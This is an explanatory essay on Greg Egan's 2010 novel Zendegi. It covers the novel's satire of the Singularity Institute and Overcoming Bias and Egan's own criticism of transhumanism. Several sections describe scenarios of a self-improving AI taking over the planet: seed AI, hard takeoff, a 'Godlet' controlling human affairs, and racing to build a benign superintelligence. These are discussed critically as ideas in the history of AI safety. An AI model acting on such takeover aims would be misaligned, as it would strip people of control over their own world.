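# Greg Egan's novel Zendegi and its satire of the Singularity Institute

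## The novel, its author and the movement it mocks

*Zendegi* is a science fiction novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan. Gollancz published it in London in June 2010, and Night Shade Books published an American edition in September. In the main story, a dying man in Tehran asks a programmer to make a software stand-in for him, so that his young son will still have a father of some kind. In a smaller strand, Egan makes fun of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits, through a rich blogger bent on living forever and an organisation, the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, that expects to build a godlike machine. Readers took these as caricatures of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit; its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky; and the blog Overcoming Bias, where he wrote alongside the economist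 Robin Hanson.

Egan was a surprising person to satirize the Singularity Institute. He had spent much of his career writing about people who live as software, and Yudkowsky was an admirer.

### Egan before *Zendegi*

Egan was born in Perth in 1961, earned a mathematics degree at the University of Western Australia and worked for a time as a programmer. He writes hard science fiction, in which the author works out how the invented science operates and keeps the plot consistent with it. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Egan, Greg* ranks him with Ted Chiang as perhaps the most rigorous speculative writer in the genre. It also notes an old complaint that his early work put explaining ideas ahead of its characters.

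Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award. In it, people of the mid-21st century can have their minds copied into computers, but computing power has become scarce and expensive. According to Fantasy Literature's review, a Copy who runs out of money is paused until the resources to run it become available. *Diaspora* (1997) is set much further in the future, when most of humanity lives as software. A cosmic disaster kills the minority who have kept their biological bodies on Earth, and the survivors scatter in search of an explanation and a refuge. Both Egan and the novel's citizens treat life without a body as perfectly normal.

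After *Schild's Ladder* (2002), Egan stopped publishing fiction for several years and worked as an advocate for refugees arriving in Australia, some of whom he came to know were Iranian. He began *Zendegi* in early 2008, shortly after he started publishing fiction again, and that October he spent two weeks in Iran, his first trip outside Australia. The trip had been in jeopardy because a synopsis he had sent his publisher, which mentioned the overthrow of the Iranian regime, leaked while his visa application was pending. The publisher quickly released a tamer one. In June 2009, before the book was published, mass protests broke out in Iran after a disputed presidential election.

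### The story

The novel has two parts, one set in 2012 and the other in 2027–28. In the first, Martin Seymour, an Australian journalist, goes to Tehran to cover a parliamentary election that turns out to be a sham, because the authorities have disqualified most of the candidates. A bystander then uses a phone to photograph a senior politician with a transgender woman after a late-night car crash. The politician belongs to the body that disqualified the candidates. In the chapter Egan (2010) released from *Zendegi*, Martin and his neighbour smuggle the woman out of hospital to protect her from whoever has come to silence her, and Martin ends up hiding in a cupboard, wearing her clothes. The scandal sets off the protests that bring down the regime.

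Nasim Golestani, a young Iranian scientist whose family fled after the secret police killed her father, watches these events from the United States. At MIT she writes software that imitates the part of a zebra finch's brain that produces song. She hopes to join the Human Connectome Project, an effort to map the wiring of the human brain. Congress refuses to fund it, and she goes home to help rebuild Iran.

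Fifteen years later Nasim runs the technical side of Zendegi (Persian for "life"), a virtual world that millions of people use for games and business. Larger competitors threaten the company, and she looks for an edge in Zendegi's background characters, which follow scripts and break down when a player does something unexpected. The brain-mapping project has meanwhile revived without her and published its data. She uses the data to build better characters. Fans love her first success, Virtual Azimi, which copies the playing skills of the captain of Iran's football team.

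Martin has stayed in Tehran, married an Iranian activist, Mahnoosh, and had a son, Javeed. After Mahnoosh dies in a car accident, Martin learns that he has cancer and will probably not live to bring the boy up. He asks Nasim for a Virtual Martin whom Javeed could visit inside Zendegi. She agrees but works on it in secret, because her characters have made enemies. Clerics denounce the characters as an insult to God, while a group called the Cis-Humanist League objects that nobody should create conscious software and then deny it control over its own life. *Russell Letson reviews Greg Egan*, published in the magazine *Locus*, lists the parties putting pressure on Nasim's research: the rich man who wants to be the first upload, the believers in self-made machine gods, industrial saboteurs with an ethical case, conservative mullahs, and fanatics with bombs. Transhumanists account for two of the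 five entries. *Zendegi* is not a novel about the Singularity Institute, and a reader who had never heard of the institute could finish the book without noticing that it attacks anyone real.

### Uploading and side-loading

The plot depends on the difference between two ways of putting a person into a computer.

Uploading means scanning the brain itself, down to the individual cells and their connections, and running the result as a program. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length paper from the Singularity Institute, describes what was then the classic method. A microscopic robot enters the brain and studies one neuron until it can predict everything the neuron will do. It then takes over that neuron's job, and the procedure repeats for every other cell, ideally without the patient losing consciousness. This doesn't require knowing what a memory is or how the brain stores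 one, because a good enough copy of the parts should reproduce the person too. Egan's earlier novels start from that assumption.

In *Zendegi* nobody can do this yet. Nasim instead uses side-loading, which starts with a generic working model of the human brain. She can build this model from the Human Connectome Project's draft map, which combines scans from thousands of dead organ donors. She then records a living person's brain activity in a magnetic resonance scanner while he performs mental tasks. The footballer replays matches in his head, and Martin responds to images and to prompts about his past. The software uses these recordings to adjust the generic model until it reacts as that person's brain did.

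Nasim's finch simulation shows the weakness of the approach fifteen years before it matters. In the scene that opens Egan's synopsis of *Zendegi*, she plays the simulated song through her speakers, and a colleague demands to know who let a bird out of the animal house. She checks the simulation's electrical activity against her files. It matches no single recording, but its statistics fall within the normal range for the species, and an expert could not have told it from the real thing. She has simulated a convincing finch, but not a particular one. That would be enough for extras in a virtual world, but Martin wants a simulation of a specific man.

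Side-loading teaches the model only what the sessions happen to bring out. Everything else is missing or stays as it was in the average of the donors. This does little harm when copying how a footballer moves, since he can rehearse his movements on demand and anyone can see whether the copy plays like him. A father's judgement is harder to draw out and check. Before he dies, Martin tests the proxy by entering Zendegi disguised as his son and misbehaving. Virtual Martin overreacts so badly that the real Martin is appalled. Nasim comes to think the Cis-Humanist League had a point, and that while bringing a whole person into software might be a noble aim, pushing through a cut-down and damaged one because the technology allows it is not.

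The last line of the book is "If you want to make it human, make it whole." In the review *Egan: Zendegi*, the blogger Wyrd Smythe wondered whether Egan was taking back his earlier fiction and decided that he was not, and that the goal still looks reachable but much harder than its enthusiasts suppose. That seems the better reading, because the last line sets a standard for copying a person, and it would be strange for a writer who thought this impossible to set one. So Egan and the transhumanists agree that a mind can run on a computer, and their quarrel is about other things.

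### The Institute and the blogs

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. He had not attended high school and had taught himself the field, according to a short biography on the book site Margins. Donations funded the Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001), Yudkowsky described its strategy as choosing the technology one wants to arrive first and speeding it up. The Institute would run its own AI project, persuade other projects to take safety seriously, and spread the theory. He thought that regulation would enforce unworkable rules and that nobody could bring about a worldwide decision not to build AI.

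*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later overview by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, instead emphasises the Institute's aim of reducing the risk of a catastrophe from self-improving machines. The two aims are compatible, and both were in circulation when Egan was writing. The organisation has since changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

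Overcoming Bias began in late 2006 as a group blog about the mistakes people make in reasoning and how to make fewer of them. Its two main writers were Yudkowsky and Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) introduces Hanson as an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky posted almost daily for long stretches, on probability, evolution, quantum mechanics, ethics and artificial intelligence. In early 2009 he moved to a new site, LessWrong, where any member could post and readers voted on the posts. The people who gathered around the two blogs became known as rationalists.

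Contributors to the blog Overcoming Bias did not all hold the Singularity Institute's views. In late 2008 its two leading contributors, Hanson and Yudkowsky, argued there at length over the Institute's central claim, that a single machine could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson, who had no post at the Institute, thought this unlikely.

The claim goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined machines clever enough to make themselves cleverer. As Yudkowsky and colleagues summarize it, each improvement would reveal opportunities for more, and the machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, including the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, spoke of the technological singularity, from which the Institute took its name.

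A seed AI is the program that would start the intelligence explosion. It need not be brilliant at first, but it must be able to improve its own design, including the parts that do the improving. In 2001 Yudkowsky distinguished a slow takeoff, which would take months or years to pass the human level, from a hard takeoff, which would reach superintelligence in weeks or hours. He argued that designers should prepare for a hard takeoff because it is more dangerous, just as engineers build a bridge for heavier traffic than they expect. But he also wrote that he considered an extremely rapid takeoff the most likely outcome.

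Friendly AI, with a capital F, was Yudkowsky's name for a machine of this kind that benefits people and keeps doing so however far it develops. The short article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) introduced the idea to newcomers by contrasting it with the hostile computers of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. A machine that can rewrite itself can also remove any restraint its makers have added, so Yudkowsky rejected lists of prohibitions like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The machine would have to want to be Friendly. He split the work into getting particular moral decisions right, building a machine able to learn what is right, and building one that wants to learn it. He thought that only the last problem was peculiar to Friendly AI, and that if the makers solved it, the machine could correct their other mistakes.

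### Yudkowsky as a reader of Egan

Many rationalists learned of the satire from a LessWrong post, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, which reproduced part of a review of *Zendegi*. The reviewer thought the attack ironic because Yudkowsky was "Egan's biggest fan". As evidence, the reviewer quoted Yudkowsky calling *Permutation City* "simply the best science-fiction book ever written" and saying that *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity".

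The words about *Diaspora* come from *Creating Friendly AI*, and the reviewer changed their subject by cutting the quotation. Yudkowsky credits one passage of the novel, his favourite, with affecting his thinking. Just before this, he writes of the book in general, "I think most of it is wrong." He still recommends it, because he knows of no better writing for giving a reader something concrete to picture.

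He needed an illustration for what he called the Sysop Scenario, in which a Friendly superintelligence becomes a sort of operating system for all the matter within human reach. People could do as they liked, but it would be physically impossible to kill, injure or alter anyone without permission, much as it is now impossible to violate the conservation of momentum. Egan had already invented a place like that. In the software cities of *Diaspora*, which he calls polises, no one can interfere with a self-aware citizen without consent, and this rule is built into the city at the lowest level. The favourite passage is about the harm the rule can cause. Nobody can step in to help a citizen who slides into madness, who may then suffer for tens of thousands of subjective years, too damaged to ask for help or even to choose death.

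Yudkowsky printed the passage twice, the second time with his own queries in brackets. He asks how the city defines consent and self-awareness. When the citizen goes mad, Yudkowsky asks, "they didn't see it coming?", and later asks why the citizen had not authorised help in advance. A reader on LessWrong later pointed out that Yudkowsky had quoted the passage as an example of something that shouldn't happen. His queries support this about the suffering, but he largely kept the principle behind the passage. The working model of good behaviour in *Creating Friendly AI* is based on individual will, which means not causing pain, death or change that a person does not want, and trying to grant what people ask for. He objected to a city that applied such a rule without considering the citizen who can no longer say what he wants.

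The debt was real but narrower than the reviewer's quotation suggests, and it did not extend to the kind of artificial intelligence the Institute feared and hoped for. In the reading list at the end of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky recommends *Diaspora* chiefly for making readers less shocked by the future. He adds that "No transhumans appear," meaning minds substantially more capable than ours. Egan's citizens live for ages and can remake themselves at will, yet they think in ways a human reader can follow. The idea of a machine that far surpasses everyone came to Yudkowsky from other writers, including Vinge.

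## Nate Caplan, the billionaire and the Bootstrap Project

The satire takes up only a few scenes, mostly from Nasim's point of view. In 2012 she works in a field that badly needs money, and by 2027 she has a technology that rich people want. Egan's transhumanists have plenty of money, and much of the comedy is about what they think it can buy.

### The man at the door

Nate Caplan comes to Nasim's door while she is still at MIT and introduces himself. When she looks puzzled, he explains, "My IQ is one hundred and sixty." He adds that he is in perfect health and can pay her half a million dollars on the spot, in any form she likes. In return, he wants to be the first person to have his whole brain recorded down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, once her field can do this reliably.

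Nasim starts closing the door on him. He asks for her email address and she refuses. As the gap narrows he tells her, panting, that she can always reach him through his blog, Overpowering Falsehood, "the number one site for rational thinking about the future".

Nasim, a stranger, looks puzzled, and Caplan takes this as a request for his test score. He also tries to reserve the chance to be uploaded first, which nobody can sell him. Nasim's research has only got as far as the song of a finch. Caplan's reasoning isn't stupid, since someone will have to go first if uploading ever works, and an early offer might help. But though he has thought hard about the distant future, he has barely considered Nasim, who wants him to go away. Egan is mocking people who make a hobby of reasoning but reason badly about an ordinary conversation.

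In another comic scene, a character called Mike wants to build software that shortens great novels automatically. It would work out scientifically what readers retain from Melville or Proust and cut the rest, so that a busy person could feel "just as Prousty in two hours" as in eight. Mike assumes that a book is worth only the impression it leaves, so any sentence that doesn't change the impression is wasted time. This joke about efficiency also foreshadows the way Nasim later copies Martin.

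### Churchland and the chain of machines

Churchland is a billionaire who doesn't want to die. Nasim watches on a screen as he announces that the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project has invited him to fund it, and he explains the plan as he understands it. The Project will build a machine that can analyse itself well enough to design and build its own successor. The successor will have a better version of every skill the first machine had, so it will design an even better machine, and the gains will grow exponentially. Within weeks, or perhaps hours, this will produce "a being of truly God-like powers". His account is a layman's version of the seed AI and hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's early papers.

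Churchland then says the machine will rule wisely and end war, disease, unhappiness and death. He has heard that it will probably take apart most of the solar system to build an enormous computer that runs on all the energy of the sun. It may spare the Earth or rebuild an improved version of it inside the computer. He says there is no point in fighting any of this, and that it would be much worse if an enemy of the United States built such a machine first. He asks his audience to imagine the "despotic superintelligence that Al Qaeda would create".

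The solar system is the broadest joke, but Nasim's reaction contains more of an argument. Before the Project found him, promoters of uploading had already persuaded Churchland that a digital resurrection was close. Uploading has known difficulties, because somebody has to preserve the brain, scan it and turn the scan into a working program. The Bootstrap Project offers to leave all of these problems to an artificial God, who will find them "trivial". Nasim thinks this was bound to happen. In her view, the promoters of uploading still have some critical faculties, but their habit of dismissing any "mere technical problems" that might stretch the timetable has damaged their judgement. People who are used to skipping some of the difficulties will find it easier to skip all of them, and they end up treating a "rickety scaffolding of untested assumptions" as "a cast-iron stairway to heaven".

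She therefore objects to the schedules. She doesn't argue that minds are sacred or that a computer could never run one, and it would be odd if she did, since she simulates brains herself.

The warning about Al Qaeda mocks a style of fundraising that presents the machine as inevitable and names a frightening rival who might build it. A donor like Churchland, who never questions whether the machine is inevitable, only has to decide who should build it, and the rival makes that choice easy.

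Nasim also has a professional reason to be annoyed. T. S. Miller, reviewing the novel for the magazine Strange Horizons, notes that the Bootstrap Project competes for funds with the Human Connectome Project, which Nasim hopes to join. She usually calls the Bootstrap Project "Bullshit Squared", as the first two words of its full name abbreviate to BS.

### Fifteen years on

By 2027 the Human Connectome Project has published its map, but the Bootstrap Project has not produced a godlike AI. Its spokesman, Esch, is as confident as ever. He tells an interviewer called Bello that a few months of studying the Connectome data have given the Project vital clues, and that it will use them to build a "Class Three Emergent Godlet" within five years. He says the machine will control the planet two or three hours later and will need only seconds to put human affairs into their best possible order.

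Bello asks how anyone can be sure, since computers make all kinds of mistakes. Egan writes that Bello "probed fearlessly", a small joke about journalists. Esch concedes this about computers that humans build and program, but argues that every Godlet in the chain will, by definition, surpass the one before it "in both intelligence and benignity", so the outcome is just a matter of logic. He says that God is coming into being and nobody can stop it.

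The Project has nothing to show for fifteen years of work, yet it can now predict the takeover to within an hour or so and has a system for grading gods. Its vital clues come from the slower, duller programme it once competed with for funding.

The argument about definitions is the best joke in the scene because it contains a real mistake. Defining a series of machines in which each is kinder than the last doesn't show that the machines people build will form such a series. Humans would also have to build and program the first machine in Esch's chain, and he has just admitted that machines of that kind can go wrong.

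Churchland gives the Project his fortune in the hope that its god will make him immortal, and he dies disappointed. The Project turns five billion dollars into "padded salaries and empty verbiage". The reviewer quoted in *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* called the Project a confidence trick but couldn't tell whether the people running it had also fooled themselves. The padded salaries suggest that someone was profiting from it, but Esch talks like a believer.

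### Caplan and Nasim in the later chapters

Caplan does better than Churchland, partly because he puts his money into something that works. He is still in touch with Nasim after she moves to Tehran, and he knows the science. Egan gives him a clear, scientifically respectable explanation of side-loading, without grand claims. Caplan places side-loading midway between uploading and ordinary neural-network training, which treats the brain as a sealed box and learns only from what the person senses and does. With side-loading, he says, "you get to peer inside the box", although you can't take it apart.

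Nasim needs money to make a proxy of Martin, who is dying and whose six-year-old son, Javeed, has already lost his mother. Caplan provides the money, but he is hard to persuade. Rethinking her tactics, Nasim wonders how to reach a man whose "entire world view had been moulded by tenth-rate science fiction". She decides that appealing to his sympathy would be useless, because she supposes he thinks being orphaned at six only makes a child try harder to come top of the class "in space academy".

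This is the most contemptuous passage about Caplan, but the line about the space academy is Nasim's guess at what he believes, and he hasn't said it himself. Strange Horizons reports that when she gets the funding, he asks whether she is "prepared to clean up the mess" if the attempt fails, and whether she will put her "botched creation out of its misery".

Caplan's question is a brutal way to talk about a copy of a dying man, but anyone should settle it before starting such a project, because a failed copy might be able to suffer. Nasim's sympathy for Martin makes the question easy to put off. Caplan doesn't seem to share that sympathy, and he asks it straight away. So her judgement of him is only half right. He is a poor audience for a sad story, but Egan has him, the most ridiculous character in the book, point out the moral problem in her plan early on.

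### Whom the characters represent

The blog is the strongest evidence. Its name, "Overpowering Falsehood", replaces each word of "Overcoming Bias" with a cruder one, and it is hard to see what else Egan could have meant. The reviewer quoted on LessWrong called the reference transparent. But Overcoming Bias had two main writers, and neither fits Caplan well.

Yudkowsky is the usual candidate for the model for Caplan. He wrote more than anyone about rationality as something to practise, and hostile readers accused him of talking about his own IQ. But Caplan is a millionaire, while Yudkowsky worked for a small nonprofit that lived on donations. More importantly, Caplan has no position in the Bootstrap Project. One LessWrong member who had read the whole novel pointed out that Egan makes him the Project's rival. Caplan funds brain research because he wants his brain scanned, while the Project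 wants to build a machine from which everything else will follow. The Project's plan is Yudkowsky's, and its spokesman in the novel is Esch. If Egan had wanted to portray Yudkowsky, he would more naturally have made him the head of the Project.

Caplan's rivalry with the Project fits Hanson better. Hanson doubted that one machine would suddenly overtake the world, and he had been writing since the 1990s about how copying minds into computers would affect the economy. Another LessWrong reader suggested that the split between Caplan and the Project exaggerates the real disagreement between the two bloggers. But Caplan's manner doesn't fit Hanson, who was a salaried economics professor rather than a rich man trying to buy his way to the front.

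The same reader brought up Bryan Caplan, an economist who worked with Hanson at George Mason University and whose best-known book was about irrational voters. Apart from the surname and the connection to Hanson, nothing in the scenes points to him, so Egan may have borrowed the name as a joke or simply liked its sound.

Other details come from transhumanism more broadly. Egan's futurists restrict their calories and modify their own genes, hoping to live until immortality is possible. A LessWrong reader remembered that Caplan had also arranged to have his body frozen after death. Many people in the movement did such things, so Caplan is most likely a composite. Egan based the name and confidence of Caplan's blog on Overcoming Bias, made its owner a wealthy enthusiast for uploading, and may have taken the surname from Bryan Caplan, a colleague of the blogger Robin Hanson at George Mason University.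 The text is not enough to establish that Egan put Yudkowsky in the novel.

The Bootstrap Project is much easier to identify as the Singularity Institute. Its term "Benign" stands in for the institute's "Friendly", and its chain of self-designed successors is the institute's central idea. No other organisation of the time was so closely associated with both.

Churchland is not obviously based on a real person. The Institute's best-known donor, the investor Peter Thiel, was in his early forties when the novel came out and had given far less than five billion dollars. The surname might be a nod to the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who argued that beliefs and desires, as people ordinarily understand them, may not exist. The name would suit a man so anxious to preserve his mind, but it may well be a coincidence.

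### Caplan's wish and Martin's

The reviewer on LessWrong thought readers were supposed to compare Caplan, who wants to survive, with Martin, who wants to bring up his son. The two men do want very different things from the same technology. Caplan wants an upload for his own benefit. Martin expects to be dead by the time his proxy starts bringing up his son, and he knows the proxy won't be him.

Martin's motives aren't perfectly selfless. He is a foreigner in Iran, where even his closest friends hold different values, and he wants his son Javeed to grow up with Martin's. Miller also wonders in Strange Horizons whether Martin is partly moved by fear of death and wants some trace of himself to survive. Still, most readers will feel for Martin and laugh at Caplan, and they could easily conclude that Egan approves of Martin's goal and disapproves of Caplan's.

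Egan makes fun of Caplan's manners and his hurry, but the ending doesn't treat his wish to go on living as foolish. Caplan asked for a scan of his whole brain, with every synapse recorded, and Nasim ends up with no objection to that if someone could carry it out properly. She rejects squeezing "some abridged, mutilated person through the first available aperture", which is what she has done to Martin. Martin was a loving father and Caplan was selfish, but by her standard it was Martin's wish that led her to do something wrong.

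Mike also uses the word "abridged" for what he wants to do to Proust. He would keep the parts of a novel that leave a measurable impression, much as Nasim keeps the parts of Martin that show up in her recordings. Egan introduces the idea even earlier, when Martin botches an attempt to digitise his record collection before leaving Australia. On the plane to Iran, a fellow passenger, Haroun, tells him that people could preserve everything if they had the patience, but they don't. In the passage that Letson quotes, Haroun adds that if we gaze at the wonders ahead and forget where we are standing, we will "trip and fall flat on our faces". His warning could apply to Churchland, who appears later in the novel.

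This impatience connects the satire to the main story. In *Zendegi, Greg Egan*, the reviewer Christian Sauve observes that science fiction tends to jump from the present to a future full of thinking machines, as if something magical happened in between. Egan sets this novel in the period between, when even the simplest simulated personality requires shortcuts and compromises, and companies do much of the work to beat their competitors. The Bootstrap Project plans to get through this period in an afternoon. Nasim laughs at the Project but then takes a shortcut herself, for a much better reason.

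### What Nasim makes

Nasim gets there by steps that seem harmless at the time. Virtual Azimi, her copy of the footballer, has his motor skills but none of his personality. His contract rules out copying his personality, which wasn't scientifically possible anyway. Nasim is sure the copy isn't conscious.

A representative of her opponents grants that her conscience may be clear about the games, but asks whether she really thinks it will stop there. No law sets a limit, so what makes her sure that it won't end with "software that even you'd call conscious"? Virtual Martin shows that he has a point. Nasim herself, rather than a less scrupulous company, builds it in secret, and while she is building it she no longer knows what it is.

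Part of Nasim's difficulty is that the proxies are made from records of real human brains. Miller compares the novel with Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, also from 2010, in which people raise artificial creatures from infancy, rather like pets. Chiang's creatures resemble living things, while Miller finds Egan's proxies closer to ghosts. Virtual Martin isn't fully human, but Nasim can't safely treat him as a mere program.

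The attempt fails at its own purpose because Virtual Martin overreacts in Martin's test, and Martin dies without the stand-in he wanted. Nasim only later accepts the wider objection that she should not have made such a mind at all.

She accepts copying a skill if nobody is there to experience anything, and she accepts copying a whole person. She rules out creating a mind because it would be useful if it has enough of a person in it to matter morally but too little to live that person's life. Making it for use is an important part of the wrong, and distinguishes this case from that of a man left incomplete by a stroke that destroys some of his memory.

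Chris Hibbert, writing in the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurists Society, complained that Egan "really side-stepped the issue". The protesters will settle for a promise to keep proxies too simple for the question of consciousness to arise, and nothing prevents another developer from building more complex ones. Hibbert also thought that because the proxy fails, Nasim avoids the hardest questions about what she has made, and that Egan had explored those questions much further in *Permutation City*.

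He is right about the promise, because the activist had asked for a law and one company's good intentions are a poor substitute. He is also largely right about the failure, although Nasim does more soul-searching than he allows. A proxy that loses its temper with a child is easy to reject, whatever one thinks about incomplete minds. Egan never makes Nasim choose between her principle and a boy who needs a father, as she would have had to if Virtual Martin had been patient and kind but still lacked most of what made up the real Martin.

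## Egan's case in his own voice

Egan shares Nasim's contempt for the Bootstrap Project. In 2008, while he was writing *Zendegi*, he made many of her complaints under his own name, first in the comments on a philosopher's blog and then in a magazine interview.

### The debate on Blackford's blog

The philosopher was Russell Blackford, an Australian who edited *The Journal of Evolution and Technology* and wrote the blog Metamagician and the Hellfire Club. In April 2008 he and his readers were arguing over whether the word "transhumanism" had too many unwelcome associations. Blackford agreed with the basic idea that people should, within limits, use technology to improve human bodies and minds, but he was sceptical of some of the ideas that usually came with it, including the Singularity.

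Blackford (2009), in *On the baggage of transhumanism*, quotes Egan as writing that "to first order", a physicist's phrase for a rough approximation, he considered calling oneself a transhumanist "a useful filter to identify crackpots". Egan allowed that the filter might be unfair to a tiny proportion of people. He advised those people to find another name for their philosophy, or to do without one, unless they wanted to sink with "the whole drooling sub-Nietzschean mob".

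James Hughes, PJ Manney and other well-known transhumanists joined the discussion, and Egan returned several times to explain himself. Dale Carrico (2008), in *Greg Egan on the Transhumanists*, quoted Egan's comments at length. Carrico was a hostile critic of transhumanism, but he urged his readers to look up the full exchange.

Egan wrote that most transhumanists might as well belong to a "religious cargo cult" that expected self-modifying AI to have magical powers. He also disliked the name, which to him implied that everything about the present human species was destined for the rubbish bin. He shared Blackford's concern that many prominent transhumanists opposed equality. He was repelled by what some of them wanted to do with the technology, such as turning Jupiter into computronium (matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible) so that they could play a vast number of characters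 at once in a role-playing game. He considered such people far more dangerous than someone who thinks the whole subject is gibberish and just wants healthy children with slightly better lives than their parents. He accepted that there are also fanatics among those who want humanity never to change, but thought the proportion was much higher among transhumanists.

In the complaint that matters most for the novel, Egan said that the ordinary transhumanists he came across online couldn't distinguish between what is imminent, plausible in the medium term, possible in the long term, and "sheer wish-fulfilment fantasy". He said the same of a substantial number of the prominent transhumanists he had read.

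Egan admitted that he spent little time on academic papers or manifestos, and that his impression of transhumanism came mostly from the popular media and from blogs he happened to see. He conceded that anyone who learned about quantum mechanics this way would conclude that crackpots ran the field. But quantum mechanics has a solid body of science behind the popular coverage, and he was much less confident that transhumanism did, since it came as much from science fiction and its fans as from philosophy.

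That is a fair way to choose what to read, since someone with limited time can skip a category of writers if most of them waste it, even if a few don't. But it doesn't show that any particular writer is wrong, and Egan's sample was too casual to support strong conclusions about the movement's best thinkers. Even Carrico, who agreed with most of what Egan said, noted that Egan had neither offered "a substantial critique" nor pretended to.

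Others shared Egan's narrower concern about the name "transhumanism". By January 2009 the World Transhumanist Association was calling itself Humanity+, partly because it worried about what the public understood by the term, and Blackford supported the change.

Egan also said in the debate that he didn't want to single anyone out for disparagement, because he hadn't read anybody's complete work. He had already begun Zendegi, in which Nate Caplan writes a blog called Overpowering Falsehood.

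### "SF-grade ideas"

Egan made the case more carefully when Blackford interviewed him for the Australian science fiction magazine *Aurealis*. The *Aurealis* interview (2009) appeared in August, but Blackford mentions in a blog post, *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), that he conducted it the year before. Egan was then about a third of the way through writing *Zendegi*.

Blackford asked Egan how he felt about being an icon to transhumanists. Egan said it didn't bother him. He was happy for people he disagreed with to enjoy his books, he didn't think they had misunderstood him, and he would have disagreed with them just as strongly if he had never written a novel on their themes. He said they were divided mainly by "the difference between science and SF-grade ideas".

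Egan calls an idea "SF-grade" if it doesn't obviously break the laws of physics or logic, which is all a novelist needs. He says even the most scrupulous science fiction writer chooses technology that lets the story happen, rather than soberly trying to predict the future. Many transhumanists, he argues, take an SF-grade idea they would like to come true and conclude that it is possible, then that it is practical, and perhaps that it is just around the corner.

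Each of those conclusions needs its own evidence, and an idea's appeal is not evidence that it will work. Many machines are physically possible but will never be built, because they cost too much, some intermediate step proves too hard, or people find an easier way to get what they wanted.

Egan had some authority here because he had taken such shortcuts himself. He told Marisa O'Keeffe (1998), in *noise! interview*, that he had "glossed over the difficulties" of scanning a brain in *Permutation City*. A real scanner would at least have to identify trillions of connections between billions of neurons and measure the strength of each one. It might also have to record much more about every cell, such as which genes were switched on. The medical scanners of the day were far too crude for this. Even after computers became powerful enough to run a copy of a person, he thought it could take another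 fifty years to learn how to make one, a delay that a reader of the novel could easily miss.

*Zendegi* partly corrects this, since nobody in the novel can yet do the scanning that Egan had earlier taken for granted. Nasim makes the same point when she objects to talk of "mere technical problems".

A simple calculation, which Egan doesn't do himself, shows why such problems matter even to an optimist. Suppose Churchland, the dying billionaire, will become immortal only if five things happen in his lifetime: someone builds a machine that can redesign itself, the improvements keep coming, the machine gains real power over the world, it turns out to be kind, and it finds a way to save him. If each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is one in thirty-two, or about 3 per cent. So a person can find every step of a plan believable and still be foolish to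 expect the result. This kind of calculation is easy to abuse, though, because almost anything looks unlikely if one divides it into enough steps.

Egan's argument shows that we can't infer that a technology is likely just because it is possible, but it doesn't show that any particular technology is unlikely. If someone gives a further reason to expect one, as I. J. Good did when he argued that clever machines would build cleverer ones, a critic still has to answer that reason.

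### The email about uploading

Egan gave *Aurealis* two examples of what he meant. The first was an email from a transhumanist who thought it criminal that not every intelligent person in the world was working on uploading. The correspondent argued that becoming immortal software would solve every significant human problem, so those who failed to hasten it would have the blood of everyone who died in the meantime on their hands.

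Egan called this attitude "stupendously naive", though he said he was as much in favour of universal immortality as anyone. He asked Blackford to imagine that uploading arrived in ten years at almost no cost, an assumption he described as surreal optimism. He said the social and political upheaval of adjusting so quickly could easily make a century of ordinary bloodshed "look like a walk in the park".

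He didn't describe the upheaval, but possible causes are easy to imagine. Governments would have to decide whether a copy can vote, who owns a copied person's property, and what to do about someone who makes a thousand copies. Many religious people would regard the copies as an abomination. In *Zendegi*, a far smaller advance, game characters with borrowed human skills, is enough to provoke sabotage, bombs and denunciations from clerics. The novel develops this part of his case more fully than the interview does.

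However, the argument is a weaker reply to the email than it sounds. About 55 million people were dying each year when Egan gave the interview. Common estimates of deaths from war in the whole twentieth century range from about 100 million to 200 million, which is two to four years of deaths from all causes at that rate. If uploading could save everyone, and if a copy counts as the same person surviving, delay would be the better choice only if the upheaval were enormously worse than those wars. Egan says it could be, but he doesn't give a reason for thinking it would be that much worse.

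Egan could have given a better answer by drawing on what he'd told O'Keeffe ten years earlier. A person is to blame for not hastening something only if there was a way to hasten it. Nobody in 2008 knew how to scan a living brain in nearly enough detail, and it isn't obvious that a few million more volunteers would have known where to begin. The correspondent had assumed that humanity needed only more willing people to achieve immortality.

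### The benign machine and the hostile one

The second example was the Singularity Institute's central idea, though Egan didn't name the Institute. He told Blackford it "utterly amazes" him that people want to hand the planet to a benign, superintelligent AI as quickly as possible. Their main argument is that otherwise a superintelligent AI that isn't benign will enslave everyone. They expect either kind to come from a seed AI that improves itself until it is effectively omnipotent.

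Churchland's speech in the novel follows the same order: the chain of machines, the godlike result and the warning about a rival, with Al Qaeda added as the villain. The speech comes in the first part of the book, so Egan may well have drafted it shortly before the interview.

The argument for building a superintelligent machine to protect people from one isn't circular, though it sounds odd. If somebody is certain to build such a machine soon, people have good reason to care who builds it first and what its goals are. Some of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb in the Second World War reasoned this way about Germany. Their logic was sound, but the German programme turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, and by the time they learned this they had nearly finished their own. The argument for building the machine first is only as strong as the evidence that there is a race, and people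 who accept it too easily can end up creating the danger they feared.

Egan's objection to the benign machine depends on his objection to seed AI. He grants that seed AI doesn't obviously violate the laws of physics or logic, and that Vernor Vinge and others have written very enjoyable fiction about it. But he says people who think it's overwhelmingly likely to happen in reality are "waving their hands at close to the speed of light".

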